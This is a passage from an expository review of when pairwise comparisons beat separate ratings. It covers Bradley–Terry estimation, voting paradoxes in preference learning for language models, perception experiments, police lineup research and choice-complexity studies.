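*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* asks which method gives the more accurate values after *n* judgments of *d* items. It measures the average squared error per item that the best possible estimation method would have in the worst case. For scores with noise σ_c, this is *d*σ_c²/*n*. For comparisons with noise σ_o, its Theorem 1 gives only a range:

0.0008κ × *d*σ_o²/*n*  to  (5/κ²) × *d*σ_o²/*n*

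Here κ is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that an item with the highest allowed value would beat one with the lowest. The theorem requires a known limit on the values, a large *n*, and judges who compare every pair equally often.

Since κ is at most 1/4, the upper end of the range is at least 400,000 times the lower. If the best item would beat the worst 98 times in 100, the factor is about 800 million. The theorem therefore cannot guarantee that comparisons give less error than scores unless their noise is less than about a ninth of the noise in scores. It cannot guarantee the reverse unless comparisons are at least 70 times as noisy as scores. Most real cases presumably lie in between. For a large set of nearly equal items, the information calculation above gives a definite threshold. After many judgments, comparisons give less error if σ_o is less than about 1.13σ_c. That figure,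 like the theorem, counts a comparison as one judgment even though the judge has to look at two items.

The theorem is still useful because *d* and *n* enter in the same way for both methods, so the noise threshold doesn't depend on them. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* extends this result to a broader class of models but doesn't determine the exact boundary. It also proves that the worst-case error is infinite if the items' values are unbounded, because comparing items whose values are far enough apart always gives the same verdict.

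### Which pairs to compare

The accuracy of the scale also depends on which pairs the judges see. Suppose an exam board divides 100 essays into two groups of 50, has markers compare every pair within each group, and links the groups with a single pair. Only that one pair, out of 2,451, gives evidence about which group is better. With this design, the total squared error grows at least as fast as the cube of the number of items, compared with the square when judges see every pair.

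Comparing every pair of 100 essays takes 4,950 comparisons. An *expander* is a sparse network with no weak links of this kind, and it achieves the same rate of growth with far fewer pairs. Comparing each essay with ten others, for example, takes only 500 comparisons. Comparing every essay with one reference essay also achieves this rate. A chain, in which each essay is compared only with its neighbours, does badly because the errors accumulate. If each comparison in a chain of 100 essays has an independent error of 1 mark, the gap between the first and last essays has an error of about 10 marks. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* tested several designs on online workers who compared the areas of circles, people's ages and the distances between cities. The errors broadly followed the theory, and were smallest with the full set of pairs and largest with the chain.

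Comparing only similar options may make each verdict more accurate but can make the overall scale less accurate. If markers compare only similar essays, their comparisons will form tight clusters with few links between them, or a long chain. The theorems don't capture this trade-off, because they assume that every comparison is equally noisy. The trade-off matters when an exam board must rank thousands of candidates, but not when someone is choosing between two drafts.

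### When no set of values fits

Real preferences may not follow the Bradley–Terry model, especially when judges disagree about what is good. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that a program fitting the model then ranks options by their average chance of beating a randomly drawn rival, provided it has the true proportion of judges who prefer each option in every pair and can give each option any value. Voting theorists call this ranking method the *Borda rule*. Fitting adjusts the values until each option's predicted win rate equals its actual win rate. Because the predicted rate rises with the value, an option with a higher win rate must get a higher value.

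The Borda rule can rank an option first even if another option beats it and everything else. Adding a near-copy of one option can also change which option ranks first. Suppose 60 percent of judges prefer A to B, 70 percent prefer A to C, and 85 percent prefer B to C. A's average win rate is 65 percent and B's is 62.5, so A comes first. Adding a copy of C raises A's average to about 67 percent and B's to 70, so B comes first, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Halpern and colleagues warn that this matters for language models, which often produce many paraphrases of the same answer.

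They also point out that many developers replace each pair's votes with the majority verdict before fitting the model. Options then rank by how many pairs they win. This would keep A first in the example, but a 51-to-49 vote would count the same as a 99-to-1 vote.

In an *intransitive* set of verdicts, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No scores can reproduce this, because A's score would have to be higher than itself. Noise alone can cause it. If three essays are equally good and each verdict is a coin toss, one set of three verdicts in four is a cycle. But a perfectly consistent judge can also produce cycles by preferring whichever essay is better on two of three criteria:

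| Essay | Rank for content | Rank for structure | Rank for spelling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

A judge who compares essays on content, structure and spelling, and prefers whichever is better on two of the three, can have preferences that form a cycle. This happens if A beats B on content and structure, B beats C on content and spelling, and C beats A on structure and spelling. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of these verdicts would give all three essays the same value and predict a 50% chance of either essay winning each comparison, although the judge's answers are completely predictable. Scoring each essay separately never produces a cycle, but only because numbers always have an order.

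Christiano handles cycles by treating the comparison as a game. Two players each choose an option, and the one whose option wins the comparison gains what the other loses. The solution is a way of choosing, possibly at random, that no rival option can beat on average. For the three essays above, the solution is to choose each a third of the time. If one option beats every other more than half the time, the solution is always to choose that option, so A would win in the voting example no matter how many copies of C there were. In training, one AI system can play both sides. Christiano claims only that the system will reach the solution if its behaviour settles down.

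A random mixture may suit a program that acts many times, but it doesn't help an exam board that must give each candidate one grade. With bare verdicts, the game also leaves out how much is at stake. If 51 percent of people slightly prefer one option and the other 49 percent would be badly harmed by it, that option wins. Halpern and colleagues report that Nash learning from human feedback, a version of the game for training language models, offers optimal guarantees about people's welfare. But even an optimal guarantee allows some loss when the training data don't include the strength of people's preferences.

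### The case for ratings

The simplest defence of ratings is that analysts can correct for differences between judges. To *standardize* a judge's scores, they subtract her average from each score and divide the result by the spread of her scores. The division removes the effect of using too much or too little of the scale. Both steps assume that judges receive similar sets of items.

Subtracting a marker's average can do more harm than good when she has read few essays, because her average may be high only because she received good ones. Suppose the essays' true marks and the markers' errors on individual essays both have a standard deviation of 10, and the board assigns essays at random. If each marker reads five essays, the subtraction makes it easier to order essays from different markers only if the standard deviation of the markers' severity is more than about 7 marks. If each reads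 50, the threshold falls to about 2 marks.

Wang and Shah's defence is more ambitious because their random rule, which favours the higher-scoring of two papers without always picking it, needs no correction of the scores. They prove that the randomness is necessary, because any fixed rule does no better than guessing with some reviewers. Always choosing the higher score fails with their lenient and strict reviewers, and a fixed rule that sometimes chooses the lower score fails when the reviewers use the scale identically.

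Adding reviewers doesn't fix the ordinary methods. If one reviewer is generous enough, the paper she reads will have the higher average no matter how many others take part, so the result depends on which paper she was assigned. Wang and Shah instead pair the scores for one paper with the scores for the other, apply their random rule to each pair, and take a majority vote. They extend the idea to many papers, with each reviewer scoring two. If every true ranking is equally likely beforehand, their method is more likely to recover the whole ranking than any method that uses only the reviewers' orderings. It uses the scores to decide the order of neighbouring papers when the reviewers' orderings don't determine it.

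The protection reduces accuracy when reviewers' scores are reliable. In a simulation where both reviewers reported the papers' true values, choosing the higher score was always right, while a version of the random rule was right only a little over 60 percent of the time. When one reviewer's scores were all too high by the full width of the scale, that version of the random rule was right about 54 or 55 percent of the time.

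This doesn't show that rating is better than comparing. In Wang and Shah's analysis, the orderings and the scores come from the same judgments, so comparing can't reduce the noise. They also restrict their claim to careful work such as peer review. They note that in quick online tasks, people's scores may not match their rankings, and rankings are often easier to give.

### Choices that need the size of a gap

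Comparisons can be perfectly accurate and still fail to identify the best choice. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves this for language model training. Suppose model A gives a better answer than model B to a medical question, and B gives a better answer than A to a request about style. A developer who cares more about the medical question prefers A overall, while one who cares more about style prefers B. Both developers would give the same verdict on each pair of answers, so any training method that uses only those verdicts must choose the same model for both, and one of them will get the wrong model.

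The Bradley–Terry model estimates the sizes of the gaps from how often each answer wins. Whitfill and Slocum object that win rates don't measure importance. Nearly everyone prefers a text without an obvious spelling mistake to the same text with it, and nearly everyone prefers correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so the model gives both improvements the same size. Under Thurstone's formula, even the tiny gap in the spelling example produces near-unanimous verdicts, because texts that differ by one word share almost all their error. Training data also usually contain only one verdict per pair, so a particular pair has no win rate to observe.

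The proof covers only comparisons of answers to the same request. A developer could instead ask people to compare whole models, or sets of answers to several requests, and their judgments would reflect the trade-off. But Whitfill and Slocum point out that someone might need weeks to decide which of two models is better overall.

Their remedy is to ask how much a person would pay to replace one answer with the other. This is still a comparative judgment, so it can remove shared error, but it also measures how strong the preference is. They collected more than 25,000 such amounts from five people, who said that giving an amount took roughly 6 to 10 percent longer than giving a verdict. In one experiment, people judged pairs of models that differed on only three requests, which made it practical to ask which model they preferred overall. Training on the amounts favoured the preferred model in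 90.3 percent of 401 cases, compared with 83.3 percent for training on verdicts. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the amounts were right 92 percent of the time and the verdicts 33 percent. Nobody paid any money, and the test shows only that people's stated amounts fit their own overall preferences, not that those preferences were sound.

### Using both

A single model can also combine ratings and comparisons. In *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) treat a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item whose value the model learns from the data. A favourable rating counts as a win over the imaginary item and an unfavourable one as a loss. This gives the scale a reference point that comparisons alone can't supply. Fageot and colleagues present their model as a generalisation of two earlier ones, from 2014 and 2019, that also combined noisy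 ratings with Bradley–Terry comparisons.

They tested the model on simulated judgments of 100 items. When a comparison used as much of the budget as a rating and the program chose items and pairs at random, mixing the two brought no benefit, and comparisons alone did slightly better than the alternatives. They then changed the conditions to resemble a recommendation system. A comparison used three or eight times as much of the budget as a rating, a few items were far better than the rest, and errors about the best items counted most. The program used some ratings to direct the comparisons towards items that seemed good. Under these conditions, a mixture beat either method alone. In the most striking case, the weighted correlation between estimated and true values was about 0.6 with one kind of judgment and above 0.9 with both. The correlation with both hardly changed as the share of the budget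 used for comparisons rose from 10 to 90 percent.

The simulated judges followed the model's own assumptions, and the program could collect as many independent ratings of an item as its budget allowed. A real person who rates the same film twice will probably remember the first rating, so the second would not be independent. The simulated comparisons also did not benefit from shared error, because the noise in a comparison did not depend on how similar the two items were. The gain came from using ratings, which took less of the budget, to find the best items, and comparisons, which took more, to separate them.

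## Laboratory experiments on perception and memory

Psychologists have measured people's errors when they compare tones, lines or faces and when they judge them one at a time. Theory can't settle how large these errors are, but experimenters can measure them because they know the right answers.

### Labelling tones one at a time

In an *absolute identification* experiment, a listener hears one tone at a time and tries to give each its number, such as 1 for the lowest and 10 for the highest. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller drew attention to how badly people do this. Listeners never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four, but they often made mistakes with five or more. However many tones the experimenter used, the answers carried no more than about 2.5 bits of information, enough to label about six tones without error. For other qualities, the limit was about five loudnesses,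 four strengths of salt solution, and 10 to 15 positions of a pointer on a line. The average over everything Miller reviewed was 2.6 bits, or six to seven categories. (People with absolute pitch can name 50 or 60 tones, which Miller could not explain.)

People can tell apart far more tones when they hear two in succession than when they hear one at a time. Stewart, Brown and Chater (2005) report in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* that the numbers people give to single stimuli are typically about 100 times as variable as their judgments of whether two stimuli differ.

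In one experiment that Stewart and his co-authors describe, widening the range of tones from 420–563 Hz to 363–652 Hz had almost no effect on how accurately people labelled them. Poor hearing therefore can't explain the limit on accuracy, because if it did, spreading the tones further apart would have made them easier to label. In another experiment, people distinguished two neighbouring stimuli almost perfectly when there were only two, but did considerably worse when the same two were part of a larger set. Most studies found that practice helped only a little.

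The essay examples so far have assumed that the marker's error is 10 marks, whichever other essays she reads. In these experiments, the error grows with the range of the set. If the same is true of marking essays, a marker will make larger errors when the essays in her pile vary more in quality, and a longer scale won't help her separate them.

### Judging against the previous item

Stewart and colleagues argue that people identify numbered tones without a lasting memory of how loud each one is. In their model, a listener judges how much the current tone differs from the previous one and adds that difference to the previous tone's number, which the experimenter has just told her. If the last tone was a 4 and this one sounds two steps louder, she answers 6. Most of her error comes from converting the difference into steps on the answer scale, so spacing the tones more widely doesn't help.

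Their model also assumes that traces of earlier differences leak into the current one. Suppose a listener hears tones 2, 6 and 5 in a row, and a fifth of each difference leaks into the next. The final tone is one step below the 6, but a fifth of the earlier four-step rise cancels most of that drop. The listener therefore estimates 5.8 instead of 5, which is closer to the previous tone and further from the one before it. Experiments show the same pattern, with a strong pull towards the previous item and a weaker push away from earlier ones.

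In one experiment that supports the model, people sorted tones into a low group and a high group, much as a pass mark divides exam scores. This should have been easy for anyone who could remember the boundary. But people were accurate only when the previous tone determined the answer, for example when the current tone was lower than a previous tone they knew was in the low group.

In another experiment, people identified sounds by loudness, from eight levels, and each sound was at random either a pure tone or a hiss. When the type of sound changed from one trial to the next, the previous sound had less influence on the answer, and people became less accurate. This suggests that they had been using the previous sound as a reference, because if it had merely biased an absolute judgment, reducing its influence should have made them more accurate. It also suggests that two sounds are easier to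 compare on loudness when they are otherwise alike, as the theory predicts for two drafts of one essay.

The effect of closeness in value is less clear. A 1982 experiment found that listeners confused neighbouring loudnesses less when each sound was at most one step from the last than when it was at least four steps away. But Brown, Marley and Lacouture (2007), in *Is absolute identification always relative?*, reported higher accuracy after large jumps and objected that the model could not predict this and still predict other effects. Stewart, in *Absolute Identification Is Relative*, replied that the model does predict the improvement when researchers fit it to individual trials, though it underestimates the size of the improvement.

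People probably keep some memory of absolute levels. When experimenters changed the loudness of the whole set from one day to the next, people's answers were biased towards the previous day's numbering. Stewart and his co-authors acknowledge this and suggest that the memory is too vague to use, or that people just don't use it. *Relative judgement is relatively difficult* reports two further experiments that count against the idea that people judge an item partly by comparing it with the previous one. Researchers therefore still dispute whether every absolute judgment is really a comparison, but it is well established that the previous item influences the answer.

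That influence is large enough to matter for scoring. If a marker reads one essay after an excellent piece and another after a poor one, the preceding pieces skew the two scores differently, so subtracting one score from the other doesn't remove the errors. If she compares the two essays directly, she at least judges both against the same reference.

### Why two intervals should beat one

*Signal-detection theory* predicts how much a second observation should improve accuracy. Suppose a listener is trying to detect a faint tone in noise. Each interval of sound makes an impression on her whose strength varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1. The strength averages 0 when there is only noise and *d*′ when the tone is present, so *d*′ measures her sensitivity. In a *yes–no task*, she hears one interval and says whether it contained the tone. If half the intervals contain it, her best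 rule is to say yes whenever the strength exceeds *d*′/2, which makes her right with probability Φ(*d*′/2).

In a *two-interval forced choice*, exactly one of two intervals contains the tone, and she says which. The theory assumes that she subtracts the second impression from the first. The difference averages +*d*′ if the tone came first and −*d*′ if it came second, so these averages are 2*d*′ apart. If the noise in the two intervals is independent, the difference has a standard deviation of √2. The separation, measured in standard deviations, is:

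2*d*′/√2 = √2 × *d*′

Her sensitivity should therefore be √2, or about 1.41, times as high as in the yes–no task. If her *d*′ in that task is 1, she should be right 76 percent of the time instead of 69.

This is the same calculation as Thurstone's law with a correlation of zero. The listener has two observations instead of one, so the improvement doesn't show that comparing sharpens perception.

Shared error would increase the advantage. If the errors in the two impressions have correlation *r*, the factor becomes √(2/(1 − *r*)), which is 2 when *r* is 0.5. A measured factor above √2 would therefore suggest that some error had cancelled. A factor below √2 would suggest that comparing had added error, for example because the listener forgot the first sound while hearing the second.

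Some experiments fit the subtraction rule well. In *Contrast detection and near threshold discrimination in human vision* (1981), people looked for faint striped patterns and compared patterns of slightly different contrast. The results agreed with a model in which the observer subtracts one impression from the other, and the noise was almost the same at every contrast tested.

Yeshurun, Carrasco and Maloney (2008), in *Bias and sensitivity in two-interval forced choice procedures*, reanalysed 17 experiments from three laboratories and ran one of their own, which compared the forced choice with two consecutive yes–no judgments with the same timing. They found little evidence that the forced choice is unbiased or that it leaves sensitivity unchanged, and they rejected the √2 prediction for their own data. Researchers therefore can't safely use √2 to convert results from one method to the other.

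### Order bias

The bias in these experiments is a preference for one interval over the other. A listener who tends to choose the second interval does well when the tone comes second and badly when it comes first. *Interval bias in 2AFC detection tasks* (2011), another reanalysis of published data, found that such effects were strong and common.

It offers an explanation that matters for near-equal options. Observers are sometimes undecided, and when they have to answer anyway, they guess with a preference for one position. Suppose a judge is undecided in 40 of 100 comparisons, picks the first item in 70 percent of those, and is right in 80 percent of the rest. She is right 76 percent of the time when the better item comes first and 60 percent when it comes second. The two orders average 68 percent, the same as with unbiased guessing, so showing every pair in both orders removes the effect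 of her position preference on her overall accuracy.

A different model, in which the observer always has an opinion but requires more evidence for one interval, fits forced-choice data as well as the guessing model does, but gives a different estimate of her sensitivity. To tell the two models apart, *Interval bias in 2AFC detection tasks* proposes letting observers say that they are undecided, and data collected this way support the guessing model. Allowing ties can therefore separate a judge's perception from her guessing habits.

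Comparisons of two successive items can also be biased by what came before the pair. *Contradictory Behavioral Biases Result from the Influence of Past Stimuli on Perception* attributes several known biases in such comparisons to earlier stimuli. So a comparison doesn't fully protect a judge from the drift that affects her separate scores. (AI judges can also favour an answer because of its position.)

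The time between two items also affects how accurately people compare them. Stewart and his co-authors review studies which found that memory for the pitch of a tone fades quickly, and that hearing a similar tone in between disrupts it further. Comparing two shades of blue side by side requires almost no memory, but comparing two long essays requires the judge to remember one while she reads the other.

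### The dispute over police lineups

A police lineup requires an absolute judgment as well as a comparison, because the culprit may not be there. In the usual kind, the *simultaneous lineup*, a witness sees six faces side by side. One is the suspect, and the other five are *fillers*, whom the police know to be innocent. In a *sequential lineup*, the witness sees the faces one at a time and says yes or no to each. In the original version, only the first yes counts.

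In 1984 the psychologist Gary Wells argued that seeing all the faces in a lineup together encourages witnesses to pick whoever looks most like the culprit. A witness who relied only on this comparison would pick someone even if all six people in a lineup were innocent. Showing the faces one at a time should instead make witnesses judge whether each face matches their memory well enough.

In 1985, Rod Lindsay and Gary Wells showed people a staged crime, then asked them to identify the culprit from either a simultaneous lineup, which presents all the faces together, or a sequential one, which presents them one at a time. When the culprit was absent, 43 percent of witnesses picked the innocent suspect from the simultaneous lineup and 17 percent from the sequential one. When he was present, 58 percent picked him from the simultaneous lineup and 50 percent from the sequential one, a difference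 that was not statistically significant. Sequential lineups seemed to prevent most mistaken identifications while losing few correct ones. Later reviews that pooled many experiments found that they significantly reduce both mistaken and correct identifications.

### Accuracy and willingness to choose

Wixted and Mickes (2014), in *A Signal-Detection-Based Diagnostic-Feature Model of Eyewitness Identification*, objected to how researchers had compared sequential and simultaneous lineups. The usual measure was the *diagnosticity ratio*, the rate of correct identifications divided by the rate of false ones. In the 1985 experiment, it was about 2.9 for sequential lineups and 1.3 for simultaneous ones. But this ratio rises whenever witnesses become more cautious, even if they are no better at telling the guilty from the innocent.

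Their example uses witnesses who see one suspect and whose memory is equally good throughout:

| Witness's threshold | Guilty suspects picked | Innocent suspects picked | Diagnosticity ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 66% | 34% | 1.9 |
| Middle | 47% | 14% | 3.4 |
| High | 25% | 2% | 12.5 |

Telling witnesses to pick only when certain could therefore make any procedure look better by this measure. Whether this instruction is desirable depends on how many suspects are guilty and on how bad it is to accuse an innocent person compared with missing a guilty one.

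To measure accuracy separately, Wixted and Mickes use a *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve. The researcher asks witnesses how confident they are, then calculates the rates of correct and false identification from only the most confident answers. This gives the first point on the curve, and including progressively less confident answers gives the rest. A procedure whose curve lies above another's yields more correct identifications for the same rate of false ones. According to Wixted and Mickes (2015), a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences endorsed this approach over the diagnosticity ratio in 2014.

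Greater caution alone doesn't easily explain the 1985 figures. In a simple signal-detection model that ignores the fillers, if witnesses at simultaneous lineups had been cautious enough to pick the culprit only 50 percent of the time, they would still have picked the innocent suspect about 35 percent of the time, compared with the 17 percent observed at sequential lineups. But the first three studies to compare whole ROC curves all found a significant advantage for simultaneous lineups.

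Some later signal-detection analyses favoured simultaneous lineups and others found the two formats equal, according to *Experimental validation of a multinomial processing tree model for analyzing eyewitness identification*. That paper's own experiments found a slight but consistent advantage for simultaneous lineups. They used a different model, which estimates the chance that a witness detects the culprit separately from her tendency to guess. The result is useful because critics object to how researchers usually apply ROC curves. *Measuring lineup fairness from eyewitness identification data using a multinomial processing tree* points out that the usual ROC analyses don't separately use how often witnesses pick fillers or reject the whole lineup.

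Counting only the witness's first yes also makes the results harder to interpret. *Toward a more comprehensive modeling of sequential lineups* explains that a witness with a low threshold will often say yes to a filler before she reaches the culprit. Lowering the threshold can then reduce correct identifications as well as increase false ones, so the results no longer form a simple curve. A sequential lineup with this rule may do worse because it ends too early, even if seeing each face alone does no harm.

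### What the faces share

Wixted and Mickes suggest that seeing faces together might help because it shows the witness which features to ignore. Suppose she remembers a young white man with an oval face and small eyes. The police looked for suspects who were young, white and male, and chose fillers to match, so those features can't distinguish the culprit from anyone else in the lineup. This is obvious when she sees six young white men together, and she can concentrate on face shape and eyes. If she sees one man alone, his age and race may influence her answer by making him seem familiar.

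Their illustration allows a rough calculation. Suppose age, race, face shape and eyes each contribute a noisy signal of how well a face matches her memory. The signal has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.25 for a feature that matches, and an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for one that doesn't. Guilty suspects match on all four features, and innocent suspects match only on age and race. If the signals are independent and she adds up all four, a guilty suspect will seem a better match than an innocent one about 72 percent of the time. If she ignores age and race, this rises to 81 percent, because the average difference between guilty and innocent suspects stays the same but the shared features no longer add noise.

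In this account, comparing faces gives the witness information that judging them separately does not. The account also implies a limit on how alike the faces should be, because if all the fillers had oval faces and small eyes, those features would stop being useful too.

An advantage for simultaneous lineups is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. Wixted and Mickes also cite experiments on learning, including one in which people got better at telling very similar faces apart after seeing them together than after seeing them one at a time. Those experiments show that side-by-side viewing can reveal distinctive features, though a witness sees the lineup only once.

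### The newest comparison

The largest recent data come from a laboratory study by Ayala and colleagues, which Wixted and Mickes (2025) reanalysed in *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*. The 6,230 participants took part online and viewed a mock crime from a simulated distance of 10 to 210 feet. In the sequential lineups, participants saw all six faces even if they had already said yes to one.

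| Result | Faces together | Faces one at a time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Picked the culprit when he was present | 64% | 56% |
| Picked anyone when he was absent | 40% | 42% |
| Estimated rate of picking an innocent suspect | 7% | 7% |
| Estimated sensitivity, *d*′ | 1.96 | 1.69 |

(The study had no designated innocent suspect, so the third row assumes that one in six of the mistaken picks would have fallen on him.)

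Participants who saw the faces together identified the culprit more often and were no more likely to pick someone when he was absent. This is strong evidence against the idea that simultaneous viewing always makes people choose too readily. It is weaker evidence about the original sequential procedure, because participants in this experiment did not have to stop at the first yes. Those in the sequential condition could also compare the faces from memory, so the difference of 8 percentage points measures the benefit of seeing the faces side by side, which may be smaller than the benefit of comparing them at all.

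Wixted and Mickes also report an earlier field study of 348 real witnesses in Houston, Texas, which estimated a *d*′ of 2.93 for simultaneous lineups and 2.03 for sequential ones. Nobody knew which suspects were guilty, so these estimates depend on a model, which also estimated that 65 percent of the suspects were innocent. Mistaken filler picks can be counted without a model because fillers are known to be innocent. Witnesses picked a filler in 26 percent of simultaneous lineups and 35 percent of sequential ones. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 6 times in 100.

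Wixted and Mickes, long-standing advocates of simultaneous lineups, acknowledge that some laboratory studies find no difference, but say every significant difference in sensitivity so far has favoured showing the faces together. On present evidence, sequential lineups probably don't improve witnesses' ability to tell the guilty from the innocent, and simultaneous lineups may improve it modestly.

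Even a witness who compares the faces in a lineup well needs an absolute standard for deciding whether to pick anyone. One plausible rule is to find the face that best matches her memory and pick it only if the match is good enough.

### From tones and faces to judgments of worth

Experimenters know the right answers, so they can measure a judge's sensitivity, bias, and willingness to choose separately, whereas agreement between judges combines all three. Researchers can't measure sensitivity this way in judgments of worth, without known right answers, but they can still test for order bias by showing judges the same two essays in both orders and checking whether the verdict changes.

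The experiments are most useful for testing general claims. If listeners favour one of two intervals when asked only which one contains a tone, nobody can assume that comparisons of essays are free of bias. But the size of an effect may be different for essays. Tones in an identification experiment usually differ in only one quality, and the listener learns the right number after each answer, while someone marking essays gets no such correction.

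Essays also differ in many ways at once, which affects how much a judge can report. In one study that Miller reviewed, sounds varied in six ways, including pitch, loudness and duration, and listeners rated each quality separately. Their answers carried 7.2 bits of information, enough to identify about 150 sounds, although they rated each quality less accurately than when it varied alone. A marker who rates content, structure and spelling separately might likewise convey more than one who gives a single overall mark.

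A marker deciding which essay is better has to weigh content against spelling, but a listener can identify a sound without deciding how much its pitch matters compared with its loudness. An experiment on loudness can't show whether the marker gives spelling too much weight, because the experimenter has already fixed what counts as louder.

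## Experiments on choice between options seen together or apart

Choosing between two holidays or two phone plans resembles marking essays more than identifying a tone does. Each option is better in some ways and worse in others, so people have to weigh the differences against each other. Experiments on such choices can test whether options with similar features are easier to compare, and whether people judge better when they see both options together.

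### Equal gaps that are not equally hard

Suppose someone can't decide between a trip to Paris and a trip to Rome, and a travel agent then offers her the same Paris trip with a small cash bonus. She would immediately choose Paris with the bonus over Paris without it, but the bonus probably wouldn't settle her choice between Paris and Rome. In both cases, the value gap is just the worth of the bonus. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) traces this example to the psychologist Amos Tversky. It also gives an older version, in which a child can't choose between a bicycle and a pony, and still can't when the shopkeeper brings out a second bicycle with a bell.

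Tversky's theory of *elimination by aspects* explains the difference by assuming that features the options share don't affect the choice. The chance of choosing the better option is one half plus half of a fraction, which is the value gap divided by the total value of the features that only one option has. Suppose each trip is worth 100 points, the bonus is worth 1, and Paris and Rome have nothing in common. The two Paris trips differ only by the bonus, so the fraction is 1/1 and the better trip is always chosen. For Paris with the bonus against Rome, the fraction is 1/201, and the better trip is chosen 50.2 percent of the time.

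In 1969, Tversky and Russo tested the idea with rectangles, whose areas anyone can measure. They showed prison inmates in Michigan many pairs and asked which rectangle had the larger area. A paper by He and Natenzon reproduces the results for three of the rectangles, one of which was slightly larger than the other two. The inmates chose the largest rectangle 85 percent of the time when the other had a similar shape, but only 67 percent of the time when the other had a different shape. The two smaller rectangles had equal areas, and when they were paired, the inmates chose each one half the time.

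Under Thurstone's formula, a success rate of 85 percent means the gap is 1.04 standard deviations of the difference, and 67 percent means it is 0.44. The noise was therefore about 2.4 times as large when the shapes differed. If the inmates' impressions of all three rectangles varied equally, and their errors were uncorrelated for different shapes, the correlation for similar shapes was about 0.82. That is well above 0.36, the level at which one comparison becomes more accurate than two independent ratings of a nearly equal pair.

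These figures alone don't prove that error cancelled, because the third rectangle might have been harder to judge. But then the inmates' impressions of it would have to vary about three times as much as their impressions of the other two, which seems a lot for a change of shape.

No model that gives each rectangle a single value can fit these results. The two smaller rectangles tie, so such a model should give them the same value and predict that the largest beats both equally often. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of all three comparisons would rate the differently shaped rectangle above the other small one and predict that people choose it in 57 percent of comparisons between the two. The model overrates this rectangle because people found it hard to compare with the largest, so it lost less often. Medin, Goldstone and Markman (1995) review research on similarity and choice,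 and describe how experiments in both fields exposed the limits of theories that convert everything into a single measure, such as utility.

### Dividing the gap by the dissimilarity

He and Natenzon study a family of models that add a measure of how unlike two options are. The chance of choosing option *i* over option *j* is:

*F*( [*u*(*i*) − *u*(*j*)] / *d*(*i*, *j*) )

Here *u* is an option's value, *d* is the dissimilarity of the pair, and *F* is a rising curve that converts the ratio into a probability. The dissimilarity must behave like a distance, so the dissimilarity between two options can't exceed the sum of their dissimilarities to a third. This family includes elimination by aspects and Thurstone's law, in which *d* is the standard deviation of the difference.

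He and Natenzon prove that choices fit some model in this family exactly when they satisfy *moderate transitivity*. For example, if A beats B 60 percent of the time and B beats C 80 percent of the time, A must beat C more than 60 percent of the time. Under the stricter Bradley–Terry model, A must beat C more than 80 percent of the time.

People often violate the stronger requirement. In one experiment that He and Natenzon describe, researchers adjusted a safe lottery and a risky one for each of 21 Caltech students until the student chose them about equally often. The students chose a third lottery, which had a better prize and a better probability than the safe one, over the safe one 95 percent of the time, but over the risky one only 78 percent of the time. Female túngara frogs, which choose mates by their calls, show the same pattern. They preferred call B to call A in 63 percent of trials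 and A to C in 84 percent, but B to C in only 69 percent.

With five options, moderate transitivity still excludes more than 94 percent of the orderings of choice rates that a consistent ranking of the options would allow. But researchers who infer dissimilarity from the choices themselves can explain away any violation of strong transitivity by saying that the options must have been dissimilar. A better test would calculate dissimilarity from the options' features and then predict which choices people will find hard.

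### Predicting which pairs are hard

Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, make that calculation. For options with several features, their formula is:

ease of comparison = *H*( |*v*ₓ − *v*ᵧ| / Σ |*β*ₖ(*x*ₖ − *y*ₖ)| )

In this formula, *v*ₓ and *v*ᵧ are the options' values, *x*ₖ and *y*ₖ are their levels of feature *k*, *β*ₖ is the correct weight for that feature, and *H* is an increasing function. The numerator is the gap between the two values, and the denominator is the sum of the differences on every feature, whichever option they favour. If the better option has advantages worth *A* in total and disadvantages worth *D*, the fraction is (*A* − *D*)/(*A* + *D*). It is 1 when the better option has no disadvantages and falls towards 0 as *D* approaches *A*.

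Shubatt and Yang illustrate the idea with phone plans. The last column below gives the monthly cost for someone who uses 11 gigabytes of data:

| Plan | Monthly fee | Price per gigabyte | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | $11.00 | $3.45 | $48.95 |
| Second | $32.00 | $1.60 | $49.60 |
| Third | $10.95 | $4.45 | $59.90 |

The first and second plans each save between $10 and $11 overall compared with the third. The first costs 5 cents more in fees and saves $11 on data, so the fraction is 0.99 and the choice is obvious. The second costs $21.05 more in fees and saves $31.35 on data, so the fraction is 0.20 and most people would need to do the arithmetic.

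In Shubatt and Yang's experiment, participants chose phone plans with two to four features for an imaginary customer whose data use they knew. Each participant made 50 choices, including 10 repeats, and had a 1 in 2 chance of a bonus that depended on how much one randomly picked choice saved the customer. When one plan was better in nearly every respect, people changed their answer on about 5 percent of repeats. When the plans' advantages largely offset each other, the rate was more than four times as high, and people also made more mistakes, took longer and felt less sure. These relationships didn't change when Shubatt and Yang controlled for the difference in cost, so closeness in cost alone can't explain them.

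They found similar patterns for lotteries and for payments at different dates, with dissimilarity measures suited to each. For lotteries, they used existing data on more than a million decisions, in which the rate of contradiction rose from 16 percent for the easiest problems to nearly 30 percent for the hardest. They then tested how well the formula predicted the share of people choosing each option, compared with leading theories of what people value:

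| Type of choice | Leading rival theory | Variation explained by rival | Variation explained by ease of comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phone plans | Relative thinking | 34% | 36% |
| Payments at different dates | Hyperbolic discounting | 79% | 89% |
| Lotteries | Cumulative prospect theory | 59% | 72% |

To estimate how much of the variation was predictable, Shubatt and Yang trained a neural network on the features of the problems and combined it with the other models. Their model captured about 70 percent of the predictable variation for phone plans and more than 90 percent for the other two. Adding the relative-thinking model raised the share of all variation explained for phone plans from 34 to 42 percent, which suggests that the two models describe different influences on choice.

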